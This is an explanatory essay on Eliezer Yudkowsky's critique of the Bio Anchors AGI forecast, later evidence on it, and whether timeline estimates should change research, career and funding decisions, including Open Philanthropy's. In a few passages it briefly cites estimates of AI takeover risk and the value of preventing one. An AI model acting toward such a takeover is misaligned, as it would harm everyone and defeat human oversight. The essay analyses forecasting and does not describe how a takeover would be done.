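# Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI timelines: whether forecasting the date should change what anyone does

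## The 2021 dialogue and its case against dating AGI from biology

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American writer and researcher who has warned for more than two decades that artificial intelligence could destroy humanity. In 2000 he co-founded the nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the danger from AI smarter than its makers. His main concern is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. A person's timeline is their estimate of when AGI will arrive. Careful forecasters give theirs as probabilities over years, and the median is the year by which they think AGI is 50 percent likely to have arrived.

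In December 2021 Yudkowsky published *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a dialogue in which he argues that nobody can date AGI from facts about brains or evolution. He debates imagined versions of earlier forecasters and finally of Open Philanthropy, a large foundation that funds AI safety work and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. Readers have taken three claims from the dialogue: that models based on biology carry no information about the date, that the best course of action is the same whatever the date, and that naming dates does harm. Any of these could be true without the others. A forecast has what decision theorists call value of information only if some possible result would change a person's choice, so even an accurate model can be worthless for a given decision. Most of the dialogue concerns the first claim, which can now be partly checked against AI progress since 2021.

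### The Bio Anchors report

Yudkowsky's main target was Bio Anchors, a forecast that Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, released in 2020. A biological anchor is a quantity from biology, such as the computing power of the brain, that a forecaster uses to estimate how much computation AGI needs. Strictly, Cotra forecast transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect on the world at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's. In the post that introduced the forecast, *Draft report on AI timelines*, she called her estimates "very much in flux" and warned that the conclusions did not yet reflect Open Philanthropy's institutional view.

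Scott Alexander explains the calculation step by step in *Biological Anchors* (2022), a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Cotra began with the computing power of the brain, which her colleague Joe Carlsmith had put at between 10^13 and 10^17 operations a second, and settled on 10^16 for a machine of equal ability. A neural network of that size would have about 10^15 parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), compared with about 10^11 in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. She then estimated the computation needed to train the larger network with 2020 methods. The estimate depends heavily on the "horizon", which is how long a system must act before anyone can tell whether a change to it helped. The horizon is a second for playing a slot machine and may be ten years for founding a company.

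Cotra could not settle the horizon, and she saw several ways to read the comparison with biology, so she used six anchors and weighted them. The research group Epoch AI set out her figures in a 2022 guide:

| Anchor | What stands in for the cost of training | Median operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32, adjusted upward | 10^28 | 5% |
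| Neural network (short, medium and long horizon) | Training a brain-sized network with 2020 methods | 10^32, 3×10^34 and 10^37 | 65% together |
| Genome | Training a system with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Evolution | The computation of all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10 percent covers the chance that every anchor is far too low.

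Cotra converted computation into a date by estimating when somebody could afford the training run. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10^17 operations, so a run of 10^33 operations would have cost ten quadrillion dollars. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years and that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years. She also assumed that the largest training budget would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to a cap of 1 percent of the largest economy's GDP. By 2040, eight halvings of each kind would reduce the cost of the run to about $150 billion, close to the largest budget she projected for that year. Across all the anchors, the method gave about a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100.

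### What a date depends on

Yudkowsky names three things that together determine when AGI arrives: the computing power people can buy, how much they know about cognition and algorithms, and how much computation an AGI would need at each level of that knowledge. Engineers who understood minds well could build an AGI on modest hardware, while those who understood little would need an enormous machine. The hardware requirement therefore falls as knowledge grows, and AGI arrives when the rising supply of computing power meets it. He thinks this is enough to predict that AGI will arrive eventually. But although anyone can graph the steady rise in computing power, nobody can graph the growth of knowledge or the hardware requirement, so nobody can say when supply will meet the requirement.

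Yudkowsky makes the point with a joke law that says the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months. Someone who knew this law was exactly true would know the problem was getting worse, but they still couldn't date the catastrophe because they wouldn't know today's minimum.

The first forecaster in the dialogue is the roboticist Hans Moravec. In *Mind Children* (1988), he used the retina, the best understood part of the brain, to estimate the whole brain's computing speed at 10^13 operations a second. He then extrapolated chip trends to predict that supercomputers would reach that speed by about 2010. They reached it in 2008, but AGI did not arrive. A defender of Bio Anchors can explain the miss by saying that Moravec counted the computation needed to run a brain and left out the far larger amount needed to train one. Yudkowsky answers that AI programs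 in 1988 had no long training phase to count, so Moravec could not have known that the field would later adopt methods that did. He expects the next change of method to make Cotra's figures wrong in the same way.

Several commenters replied that Moravec never predicted AGI for 2010. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had helped Cotra with her report, quoted a passage in which Moravec expects $10 million supercomputers to reach the necessary power before 2010 and $1,000 home computers to reach it by 2030. Christiano took this to mean that Moravec expected large effects between those years. Another commenter found the phrase "Human equivalence in 40 years" in the book, which points to 2028. Yudkowsky suggested that Moravec had moved his date in a 1998 version of the argument, but the phrase comes from the 1988 text. The correction weakens the claim in the dialogue's subtitle, "The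 Trick That Never Works". If Moravec meant the 2020s, nobody could yet say in 2021 that his comparison with the brain had failed, and many forecasters today would call his date a little early.

### Watts and operations

By Yudkowsky's account, somebody on the internet calculated around 2006 that animal brains had performed roughly 10^43 operations before modern humans appeared, and concluded that AGI was a long way off. Yudkowsky's reply, the central argument of the dialogue, compares computation to energy. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody infers that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because everyone can see that brains and chips use energy in completely different ways. He argues that they will use computation in completely different ways too. Comparing their computation seems more reasonable, he says, only because people know so little about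 how brains use it and nothing about how the first AGI will.

He also held that the evolutionary total was bound to be too high, because someone would re-run evolution only if they had no idea how to design a mind, and almost any gain in knowledge would reveal a method that needs less computation.

Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, responded to the wattage example in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, published later the same month. He wrote that he would take a forecast based on power use seriously if AI improved reliably as it used more power, if insect-like abilities had appeared at about insect levels of power, if power use were just now nearing that of the brain, and if no better measure were available. Computation comes much closer than wattage to meeting these conditions, because AI systems had improved for years as researchers gave them more of it. The 20-watt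 argument does show that equaling the brain on some measure isn't enough to conclude that a machine is as able as the brain, but it doesn't show that computation is useless for measuring progress.

Karnofsky also wanted to keep the evolutionary total as a ceiling, arguing that human researchers can surely use computation at least as intelligently as evolution did. The commenter Adam Shimi objected that evolution and human research follow different paths, and that a ceiling so high is no help in predicting dates. Karnofsky answered that even the evolution anchor, taken alone, implies about a 50 percent chance of transformative AI this century, which would be news to a reader who had assumed AGI was centuries away.

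### Can one number stand for progress in knowledge?

Bio Anchors did account for growing knowledge, by assuming that better algorithms halve the computation needed every two to three years. Yudkowsky applied this assumption to the past. If progress were that smooth, he argued, people using only the techniques of 2006 should have been able to build a professional-level Go player with 8 to 16 times the computation of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program of the mid-2010s. He thought this was absurd, because the neural networks of 2006 stopped working when they had more than a few layers.

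Cotra replied in the comments that the term allows for techniques invented along the way. She had imagined a sizeable team of good researchers with a few years and a huge budget, and asked how much money their best plan would take. On that definition, she thought researchers could have matched AlphaGo several years earlier with significantly more computation, and the GPT models a couple of years earlier with somewhat more. Her answer removes the absurdity, but no one can run the experiment, so the rate of improvement becomes a matter of judgment.

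In computer chess, whether hardware or algorithms mattered more depends on the measure. Christiano reported that modern algorithms would have cut the cost of the computation needed to win the 1995 computer chess championship by a factor of about 50, and modern hardware by a factor of far more than 1,000. But algorithms mattered more for reaching the standard of 2015, which the 1995 programs could not have met with any affordable amount of hardware. Mark Xu, another commenter, explained both results by proposing that each algorithm makes good use of computation only up to some limit, and that new algorithms mostly raise the limit. If so, a forecaster can treat computation as the main driver as long as researchers keep finding the next algorithm in time. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could predict when those discoveries would come.

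### Bounds, rivals and the thirty-year rule

Karnofsky's broader defence was that Yudkowsky had mistaken the report's purpose. In his 2021 essay *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agreed that nobody would build transformative AI by the brute-force route whose cost Cotra had estimated. But he argued that once that route becomes affordable, somebody will take it or find a cheaper one, so the date it becomes affordable is a soft upper limit on when transformative AI arrives. From this and other considerations, he put the chance of transformative AI at 10 percent or more by 2036, about half by 2060 and two in three by 2100.

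Yudkowsky had anticipated this point and answered that a route sets an upper limit only if it works, and he doubted this one would. Karnofsky thought something close to it probably would. The bounding defence also doesn't fully fit the report. In a passage Karnofsky quotes, Cotra says some considerations make her probabilities too low and others too high, and recommends reading the result as "a rough central estimate". That is a claim about when AI will arrive, so Yudkowsky was entitled to attack it as one.

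Christiano asked what other method had done better. As far as he could tell, forecasts in the style of the biological anchors had fared fairly well against the alternatives, and he argued that a critic who says a trick never works owes readers a comparison. Yudkowsky offered no comparison and declined to state a median year, conceding only that his behaviour implied one well before 2050. Oliver Habryka, a fellow commenter, answered that a person can rightly reject a method without having another ready. Christiano accepted this and limited his complaint to the claim about the method's track record.

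To criticize the track record of such forecasts, Yudkowsky cited a rule of thumb he credits to Charles Platt, that people always forecast human-level AI to be thirty years away. The novelist Vernor Vinge gave thirty years in a 1993 speech, perhaps as a nod to Platt, whom he cites. Cotra's median in 2020 was about 2050, again about thirty years away. Because her model had so many adjustable inputs, Yudkowsky suspected that it had simply produced the number that sounds reasonable.

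The data support only a loose version of the rule. Matthew Barnett drew Platt's line on a chart of past predictions and at first found a good match. When Karnofsky disputed this, Barnett fitted a regression and agreed that the match was poor; the trend would have put a 2020 forecast more than thirty years out. Dropping every prediction later than 2100, a cutoff he called arbitrary, improved the fit and gave a median distance of 25 years. Alexander changed several of the adjustable inputs at once, including the weights, the spending cap and both halving times, and the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. But some of his changes made the date earlier and others made it later, so the combined result doesn't show how much the date could depend on a single input.

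### The concession

Late in the dialogue, the imagined Open Philanthropy points out an inconsistency in Yudkowsky's position. He has said both that the anchors provide no information about when AGI will arrive and that the resulting forecast is predictably too late. If nobody knows whether the approach whose computation Cotra estimated would work, AGI might need more computation than Cotra allowed, and the forecast could be too early instead of too late. Yudkowsky grants "some justice to that" and restates his view as two opinions. He thinks biological estimates by themselves provide very little information about arrival times. Separately, his own picture of how AI develops leads him to think Cotra's dates are too late.

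The reasons for the second opinion are ordinary. Knowledge accumulates and is rarely lost, companies pay people to find cheaper methods, and thirty years is long enough for several large changes in an intensively studied field. Events could therefore support one opinion and count against the other, which is roughly what has happened.

### The record so far

Alexander returned to the subject in February 2026 in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, on Astral Codex Ten. He credits Cotra with seeing that AI would improve mainly because developers used more computation, and with coming close on both spending and the price of chips. Her extrapolation to a $1 billion training run by 2025 had struck him in 2022 as "kind of absurd", but in the 2026 post he wrote that she had more or less predicted the boom in data centres.

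Cotra's median had nonetheless become hard to defend. Most forecasts by then ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and she had moved her own to 2040 in 2022. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. He defines an automated coder as an AI so useful that its developer would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

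Alexander traces most of the error to the rate of algorithmic progress. Cotra had assumed improvement of about 30 percent a year, but Epoch AI later measured it at 200 percent, a tripling. With growth in computation included, her assumptions implied that the effective computation behind the best AI would multiply by 3.6 each year, when the real figure was 10.7. Over five years, the first rate compounds to a factor of about 600 and the second to about 140,000. Her main source was a study of image recognition by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who found that the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months. She lengthened this to two or three years because she expected progress on a transformative system to be harder, and said she had spent less time on this input than on any other. Later research indicated that algorithms improve faster on hard, frontier problems than on easy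 ones like image recognition.

When John Crox put the measured rates into Tom Davidson's updated version of the model, it gave 2030. Alexander thinks this vindicates the model's structure, because correcting one or two inputs yields a date that now looks sensible. The result counts against Yudkowsky's advice to throw the whole model away. But Crox had five years of data that no one had in 2020, and agreement with current opinion is weaker evidence than the actual arrival of AGI would be. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten also pointed out that Cotra's 2022 revision contained about five changes that shortened her timeline, and that none was simply a faster rate of algorithmic progress. The commenter could not show that social pressure had shaped these changes, but that is hard to rule out when a model can be adjusted in so many places.

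Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's date was too late, and in the dialogue he had mocked the algorithmic term as a "tunable" parameter. He was less right about the reason. Alexander finds no paradigm change since 2020 large enough to break the measurements, only a smaller jump around 2024, when developers began letting models compute for longer before answering. But Yudkowsky had allowed that AGI might come early by a route researchers already knew.

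In one of two more specific side remarks, Yudkowsky suspected that the exact GPT design, scaled up to brain size and trained with the techniques of 2021, would level off at about the ability of GPT-4, which did not yet exist, "but not much better". Taken literally, the prediction remains untested, because no developer has trained an unmodified GPT at that scale, and later systems add reinforcement learning and long reasoning. As a guide to how far descendants of the design would go, it was badly wrong. By early 2026, according to Alexander, models were completing tasks that take people hours and were close to completing tasks that take a day. The title of Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) describes software engineering far beyond GPT-4's abilities.

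The other remark concerned mixture-of-experts, a technique in which only part of a network works on any given input. Yudkowsky said he mainly expected it to go nowhere, and that he would have kept quiet about it if he had thought it promising. It has since become a standard design. DeepSeek's V3 model of December 2024 uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each fragment of text, and Moonshot's Kimi K2 and OpenAI's open-weight models also use the technique. Yudkowsky had allowed for this outcome as well, writing that if the technique did succeed, it would illustrate how engineers find more efficient methods than the one a forecaster has assumed.

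## From "the date cannot be known" to "plan without a date"

Late in the dialogue, Yudkowsky tells readers who have no inside knowledge about timing that they need "a general policy which doesn't get more than two years of warning", and adds that they may get less if they don't watch the signs closely. Because the policy is about how much warning people will get, someone who believes AGI is decades away can still follow it. It rules out plans that depend on learning the date well ahead, such as a plan to start safety research five years before AGI arrives.

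Yudkowsky doesn't say in the dialogue, or in a 2017 essay about preparing for AGI, that better estimates would leave the choices of MIRI and funders unchanged. Many readers infer this stronger conclusion, but parts of the dialogue count against it. He writes that he would "love to know the timelines too", and he accepts that people's plans always give more weight to some arrival dates than to others, whether or not they state any probabilities.

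### Waiting for a fire alarm

In the 2017 essay, Yudkowsky argues against waiting until AGI looks near to start work on its dangers. He begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in questionnaires while smoke entered the room. By his account, students responded 75 percent of the time when alone, but only 10 percent of the time when sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke. He thinks a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but people obey it because once it sounds, everyone knows that nobody will look foolish for leaving.

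Yudkowsky predicts that people will be able to dispute every sign that AGI is near until it arrives. If they ever did agree, so many would rush to help that a latecomer would add little. He suggests that anyone who feels too uncertain to act imagine a world where AGI has the same chance of arriving by the same year, but everyone shares that estimate and agrees on the right response. If acting would feel easy in that world, uncertainty about the date isn't what is stopping them, so a better forecast wouldn't help.

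Yudkowsky argues that we can't rely on experts to warn us either. In 1901 Wilbur Wright said powered flight was fifty years away, and he and his brother flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw one. Yudkowsky thinks people call a technology distant when they can't see how to build it, which can be the case whether it is fifty years away or two. He also cites a survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. Respondents who were asked about machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people gave a combined 50 percent chance of this within 44 years. For others, who were asked about machines able to take over every occupation, the figure was 121 years. The two questions describe nearly the same achievement, so most of the 77-year gap must come from the wording.

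The essay borrows an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which astronomers see an alien ship that will land in thirty years. People would start preparing at once, and anyone who preferred to wait would have to give the others a schedule of what to do and when to start. This is a good argument against doing nothing, provided some useful work is available now. But the people in the example know the landing date, and they couldn't write the schedule without it. The essay leaves open whether a date should affect which work comes first.

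### What a forecast is worth

To put a number on the value of information, compare how well a person can expect to do with the information and without it. Suppose someone must pick one of two projects, whose benefits depend on whether AGI arrives within ten years:

| Project | AGI within ten years | AGI later |
|---|---|---|
| Quick | 4 units | 4 units |
| Slow | 0 units | 10 units |

If the chance of AGI within ten years is p, the slow project is worth 10 × (1 − p) on average, which is more than 4 as long as p is below 60 percent. A forecast that raises p from 30 to 50 percent cuts the slow project's value from 7 to 5 but doesn't change the choice, while one that raises p from 50 to 70 percent cuts the value to 3 and reverses the choice.

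If the chance of early AGI is 50 percent, the slow project is the best choice, worth 5 units on average. Someone who could first learn whether AGI was coming early would pick the quick project if it was and the slow one if it wasn't, for an average of 7. Perfect knowledge is therefore worth 2 units, and a model whose output is unrelated to the truth is worth nothing.

A slightly informative model is also worth nothing. Suppose a model is right 55 percent of the time about which side of the ten-year line AGI falls on. If it predicts "early," p rises only to 55 percent, and the slow project is still the better choice. The model must be right more than 60 percent of the time to change the choice, and at 80 percent it is worth 1 unit. So Yudkowsky doesn't need to prove that biological anchors carry no information, since very little information is also useless for some decisions.

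Now add a third project that yields 5 units if AGI comes early and 11 if it comes late. It beats both of the others in either case, so even knowing the exact date wouldn't change which project to choose. A critic can show that a model is uninformative by examining the model, as Yudkowsky did with Bio Anchors. But showing that the date doesn't affect a choice requires comparing the available options, which Yudkowsky doesn't do in the dialogue.

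Reliable warning would also remove the need for a forecast in the example. If the quick project takes less than two years, a person could start the slow one and switch when a two-year warning came, collecting 4 units in the early case and 10 in the late one. But Yudkowsky treats two years as the most warning anyone should expect, and thinks even that may not come, so nobody can rely on switching in time.

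### Degrees and books

Kokotajlo raised the practical objection in the comments on Yudkowsky's dialogue. He agreed that Cotra's median was too late, but thought that probabilities over arrival dates matter when advising people on whether to go to graduate school or choosing a research project. He acknowledged that Yudkowsky might agree. Adam Shimi replied that Yudkowsky seems to value such probabilities and only doubts that anyone can get good ones.

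A post on the blog Multiplier works through the graduate school case. A student could spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy, which would make them 40 percent more effective each year until the end of 2036. If they treat a median forecast of late 2033 as a deadline, the options tie, because five years at 1.4 times the effect equal seven years of ordinary work. But the important decisions about AI will be spread over many years, before and after the median. The post uses a rough distribution from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who puts 15 percent of the importance before 2029, 25 percent in the next four years, 20 percent in the four after that and the rest later. Up to the end of 2036, skipping the degree scores 60 points, while taking it scores 63, because the student misses the first 15 but is 1.4 times as effective for the other 45.

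The answer reverses once the student considers leverage, which is how much difference a given amount of work makes in each period. Greenblatt argues that work aimed at early AGI has more leverage because fewer people are doing it and because its likely setting is already visible, including the companies and political leaders involved. The post counts work before 2029 as three times as valuable as work between 2029 and 2036, and the degree loses heavily. The multiplier comes from a survey that asked a slightly different question, and the post says it may be totally wrong, but any multiplier above 1.2 reverses the answer. If the multiplier is three and the 2029 to 2036 share of importance stays the same, the share before 2029 would have to fall from 15 percent to below 6 percent for the degree to win again. Most updates to a forecast are smaller than that, so the student would learn more by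 studying leverage than by refining the date.

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* (2026) that people should plan across the whole range of plausible dates. His median for transformative AI is 2038, and he gives it an 80 percent chance of arriving between 3 and 100 years from now. He compares officials who pick a convenient date from such a range to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

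Ord once thought it was too late to write another book, because a book takes about five years to have an effect. He now thinks he overrated this argument. He gives transformative AI about a 20 percent chance of arriving within five years, so a new book would keep 80 percent of the value it would otherwise have. When someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, he guesses that it is still the best about half the time after they allow for AI. He thinks governments do too little to prepare for AI arriving early, while people already working on AI risk may do too little to prepare for it arriving late.

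Greenblatt, replying to Ord, accepted much of this but thought most people should still focus on early dates. He thinks early dates offer more leverage, and he expects work designed for an early arrival to remain useful if AGI comes late, while the reverse is less often true. He also gives early dates more probability, estimating a 50 percent chance that AI will fully automate AI research by March 2031.

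Ord and Greenblatt forecast somewhat different events, but treating their forecasts as rival answers to Ord's question shows how much the difference between them matters. If a book is worthless once AI has transformed the world, Ord should write it when it would otherwise be worth more than 1.25 times as much as a quick alternative, and Greenblatt only when it would be worth more than twice as much. Leaving leverage aside, they would disagree only about books between those two values. Both should write a book worth three times the alternative, so learning whose forecast was better would not change that decision.

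### Spending schedules

A funder can choose how much to spend each year, so a date can change how much it spends now even when it doesn't change what it supports. Spending earlier gives research more time to produce results, while money left invested can grow. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, modelled this choice and tentatively concluded that funders together should spend at least 5 percent of their capital on AI risk each year, and in some cases up to 35 percent. Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders were actually spending no more than 3 percent.

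*How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Tristan Cook, 2022) extends the model to measure the value of better forecasts. The funder is unsure whether to believe a forecast with a median of 2027 or one with a median of 2039. It picks the schedule that gives the best chance of AGI going well, counting later success for less. If the funder goes from near certainty in the 2039 forecast to near certainty in the 2027 one, switching to the new best schedule raises its expected success by 40 percent. Switching after the opposite change of mind raises it by 20 percent.

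Moving from 40 to 60 percent confidence in either forecast has very little effect on the value of the schedule, and shifts of less than 10 percentage points have little or none. The combined median is 2028 with 75 percent confidence in the early forecast and 2033 with 25 percent. A funder that starts near the middle of that range can therefore ignore most revisions of about a year, such as Kokotajlo's in early 2026.

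The percentages depend on guesses about how quickly extra spending loses its effect and how hard it is to make AGI safe. Cook's account is inconsistent about which mistake is worse. In the summary, the larger gain goes to a funder wrongly confident in the later date, but in the list of results it goes to one wrongly confident in the earlier date. In another spending model, from *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, recommended spending never exceeds 5 percent a year, even with an aggressive timeline. Cook thought actual spending was too low even for the later forecast. If Cook was right, the date affected how much more to spend in 2022, but not whether to spend more.

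Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. The value of preventing an AI takeover depends both on how much people can reduce the risk and on how good the future would be without a takeover. One of the note's two estimators thought that future would be 29 percent better in the 2035 world than in the 2027 world, and the other thought it would be 54 percent better, mainly because a sudden early transition makes it easier for a few people to seize power. Someone should therefore concentrate on the 2027 world only if they can reduce the risk about 1.3 to 1.5 times as much in that world as in the 2035 world.

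Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may meet that condition. Funders probably can't, because they would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars well in so short a time. Forethought therefore advises them to focus on dates nearer 2035. For people trying to improve the future beyond preventing a takeover, it tentatively suggests 2045. It also argues that shares in today's leading AI companies are a better investment if AGI is near, while outreach to school pupils and building a safety field in China are worth more if AGI is distant.

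These recommendations depend on dates, but the numbers behind them are weak. One estimator scored the value of the future three to five times as high as the other did, and both thought that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have put 2027 ahead. A funder following the note would still need to judge how likely each scenario is, because Forethought deliberately left those probabilities out.

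### An option for every date

Holly Elmore (2025), in *Enough about AI timelines*, argues that people with a strong plan can ignore most changes in forecasts. She leads PauseAI US, which campaigns for an indefinite pause in developing the most advanced AI models. In her view, the danger has for years been close enough to justify a pause, so forecasts that AGI will arrive somewhat sooner or later don't change the case for one. She thinks an intervention that depends on every such update is probably too fragile to be worth pursuing. She still accepts that a good estimate can inform a person's work and help persuade others.

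Elmore claims to have found the third project in the worked example, and MIRI's later call for a halt could be defended in the same way. The claim depends on whether a pause is a good idea, which people dispute. A commenter on Ord's essay who favours a pause thought it was clearly the best response if AGI is near, but was less sure if AGI is distant, because some slower research might then be worth more. Even a committed campaigner has choices that depend on timing. Another commenter, replying to Elmore, pointed out that political strategy should depend on whether the present US administration will make the most important decisions, and on whether the people making them will remember what campaigners said in 2025.

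Elmore is more persuasive about how people misuse forecasts. She has seen them drop projects that might have peaked in 2029 and spend months looking for something faster, which often turned out worse. They treat the median as a deadline and forget that a project can do good before its peak, or that AGI may arrive after the median. Yudkowsky similarly considers naming particular years "cognitively harmful", partly because he fears that any probabilities he put into words would be worse than his intuitions. These concerns are reasons to handle dates carefully, but they don't show that dates are irrelevant. The student who mistakes a median for a deadline may still need the forecast, but has to learn to use it better.

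### Are the last two years here?

Yudkowsky makes one exception to his scepticism about timing AGI. He allows that it may become possible when AGI is about two years away, at least for people close to the work. Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (November 2026) that Christiano told a Toronto audience there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an automated research intern and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, less than a year and a half away.

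In the dialogue, Yudkowsky proposes a test for such claims. He expects anyone who can time AGI to make bold, correct predictions about nearer events first. OpenAI's intern is some evidence of this kind, though the company chose the goal and judged its own success. An automated researcher would not be AGI as most people define it, even if it brought AGI much closer. Christiano was describing a high risk of takeover within three years, and AGI could still arrive later than that.

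Informed people also disagree about the date. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Ord kept his median of 2038 but said he couldn't rule out transformative AI within nine months. Yudkowsky expected disagreement to last until AGI had almost arrived, but he also noted that some people say an invention is two years away when it is fifty years away. An outsider would therefore hear a mix of near and distant forecasts whether AGI was near or far off.

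People inside the leading companies may now be able to predict when AGI will arrive, but outsiders can't yet verify this. The two-year rule doesn't require them to, because it already calls for plans that would work with no more notice than they have now. The rule also gives them no reason to abandon all slower projects. Even Greenblatt's forecast, which is early by most standards, gives only a 25 percent chance that AI will fully automate AI research by September 2028. If automation would make a project worthless, one due to finish that month would still keep about three quarters of its expected value.

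## Open Philanthropy: did a forecast direct the money?

Open Philanthropy is a good test of whether timelines change what a funder does, because people on both sides of the dispute have described its decisions. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) accused the foundation of holding bad timelines and bad estimates of the chance that AI would ruin humanity. He made the same charge against effective altruism, the movement around the foundation that tries to find how to do the most good, and especially against its members in Oxford. He believed these views were "in control of funding" and had crowded out saner ones. If he is right, a forecast he considered worthless determined for years who got money for AI safety. He had been saying this in private, felt guilty that nobody had been able to answer, and asked insiders to prove him wrong.

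### The charge

Yudkowsky's main evidence is two reports from the foundation. Cotra's Bio Anchors gave a median timeline of about thirty years, and Joe Carlsmith's report put the risk of catastrophe from power-seeking AI at about 5 percent. Yudkowsky recalls staff telling him in person that the two reports represented the foundation's view, and that MIRI should address roughly those premises if it wanted a grant. He also recalls that leaders who disagreed with Cotra mostly expected AGI later than she did.

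He then asked for evidence either that people who expected AGI within thirty years, or who put the chance of ruin above 10 percent, had directed substantial money, or that the foundation had put its reputation behind their views. The evidence had to predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, because he thinks people stopped losing social standing for short timelines after that. Tolerance of internal disagreement would not count, and neither would a public statement conceding a 10 percent chance of AGI by 2036. He compared such statements to a well-dressed passenger on a sinking ship announcing a 10 percent chance that it will sink as early as next week, just as others start to notice the lifeboats.

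### What people at the foundation believed

The replies largely confirm his account of the foundation's general view. Replying to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* on LessWrong, a former researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which the foundation funded, accepted "~30 year median timelines" and about a 10 percent chance of ruin as a fair summary for 2020. Karnofsky, who oversaw the foundation's work on AI risk from 2016 to 2022, pointed to his 2021 estimate of even odds by 2060, a later date than Cotra's. He said it had described his thinking for several years. At the time he could have sympathised with someone who put the chance by 2036 as high as 40 to 50 percent, but no higher. He now puts it above 50 percent by about 2031.

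Individual staff members held other views. Buck Shlegeris, the chief technology officer of Redwood Research, replied that many of them had medians under thirty years and many put the risk above 10 percent. The philosopher Will MacAskill, a leading figure in effective altruism, remembered close advisers to the foundation with timelines of ten to twenty years. He had the impression that people around it generally expected AI sooner than Cotra forecast in her report. Neither gave figures for particular staff members.

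Tom Davidson's work is firmer evidence. His *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023) presented a draft report, written for the foundation, that built on Bio Anchors. According to the former CHAI researcher, the report corrected a major omission in Cotra's model, which had left out the help AI would give to AI research before it became transformative. The report reached significantly shorter timelines, the researcher says. Scott Alexander explains in *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* that Davidson expected about three years between AI that could do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them.

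Davidson's report came out in January 2023, but an engineer who had worked on it said the basic model and argument were in a spreadsheet by December 2021, the month of Yudkowsky's dialogue. Davidson then spent a year adding features, answering feedback and checking robustness, and a nearly final version was ready well before ChatGPT. This rebuts the suspicion that the foundation discovered shorter timelines only when they became popular, but it doesn't show that anyone approved a grant because of the spreadsheet.

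Toby Ord answered the claim about Oxford with records from 2017, when he had asked well-known staff at the university's Future of Humanity Institute to draw their probabilities for AGI over time without seeing one another's curves. The eight medians were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079, so the group's median was 2034, seventeen years away. Yudkowsky had named MacAskill as an example of the Oxford view. MacAskill conceded that his own timelines had been wrong, but said that people shouldn't treat him as representative of his colleagues. Ord's figures are strong evidence against the claim that Oxford as a whole expected AGI late, but they don't show who controlled the foundation's money.

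Another commenter described a private talk in 2018 by two people who worked closely with the foundation or advised it on AI. They wanted to take short timelines seriously but asked the audience to keep this confidential, because they feared others would conclude that AI was important without concluding that it was dangerous. If the commenter remembers correctly, some people near the foundation thought that naming early dates could do harm. This would also support part of Yudkowsky's complaint, because views kept secret get no public backing.

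### How dates entered the grants

The best record of someone using a date in a decision is a 2016 essay by Karnofsky, which Open Philanthropy lists on its website as background to its decision to fund work on AI risk. Karnofsky argued that there was at least a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2036. In a passage that Shlegeris quoted, he wrote that AI would probably have been a focus area without this belief, but that it was "important to prioritize the cause as highly as we're planning to".

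So the foundation stated in advance that a date affected how much it would do, but that date was an early possibility, not the median. If Cotra had later moved her median by five years in either direction while leaving the chance by 2036 at 10 percent or more, Karnofsky's stated reason would have been just as good.

Shlegeris also claimed that most of the foundation's AI safety money went to work aimed at scenarios with earlier AGI and higher risk than the official view implied. Many staff thought those scenarios were easier to influence, so they judged grants partly by how they would do if AGI came early. The former CHAI researcher agreed about technical research, and thought the foundation's late median date for AGI had made little difference there.

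Suppose one grant helps only if AGI arrives within twenty years, another helps only if it arrives later, and the early grant does three times as much good when it helps. The early grant is then better whenever the chance of AGI within twenty years is above 25 percent. Funders who put that chance at 30 and 70 percent would make the same choice, even though their medians might be decades apart. But a funder at 10 percent would choose the early grant only if it did more than nine times as much good. Leverage can therefore make a wrong median harmless, but only over a certain range, and nobody in the thread said what multiplier the staff had in mind.

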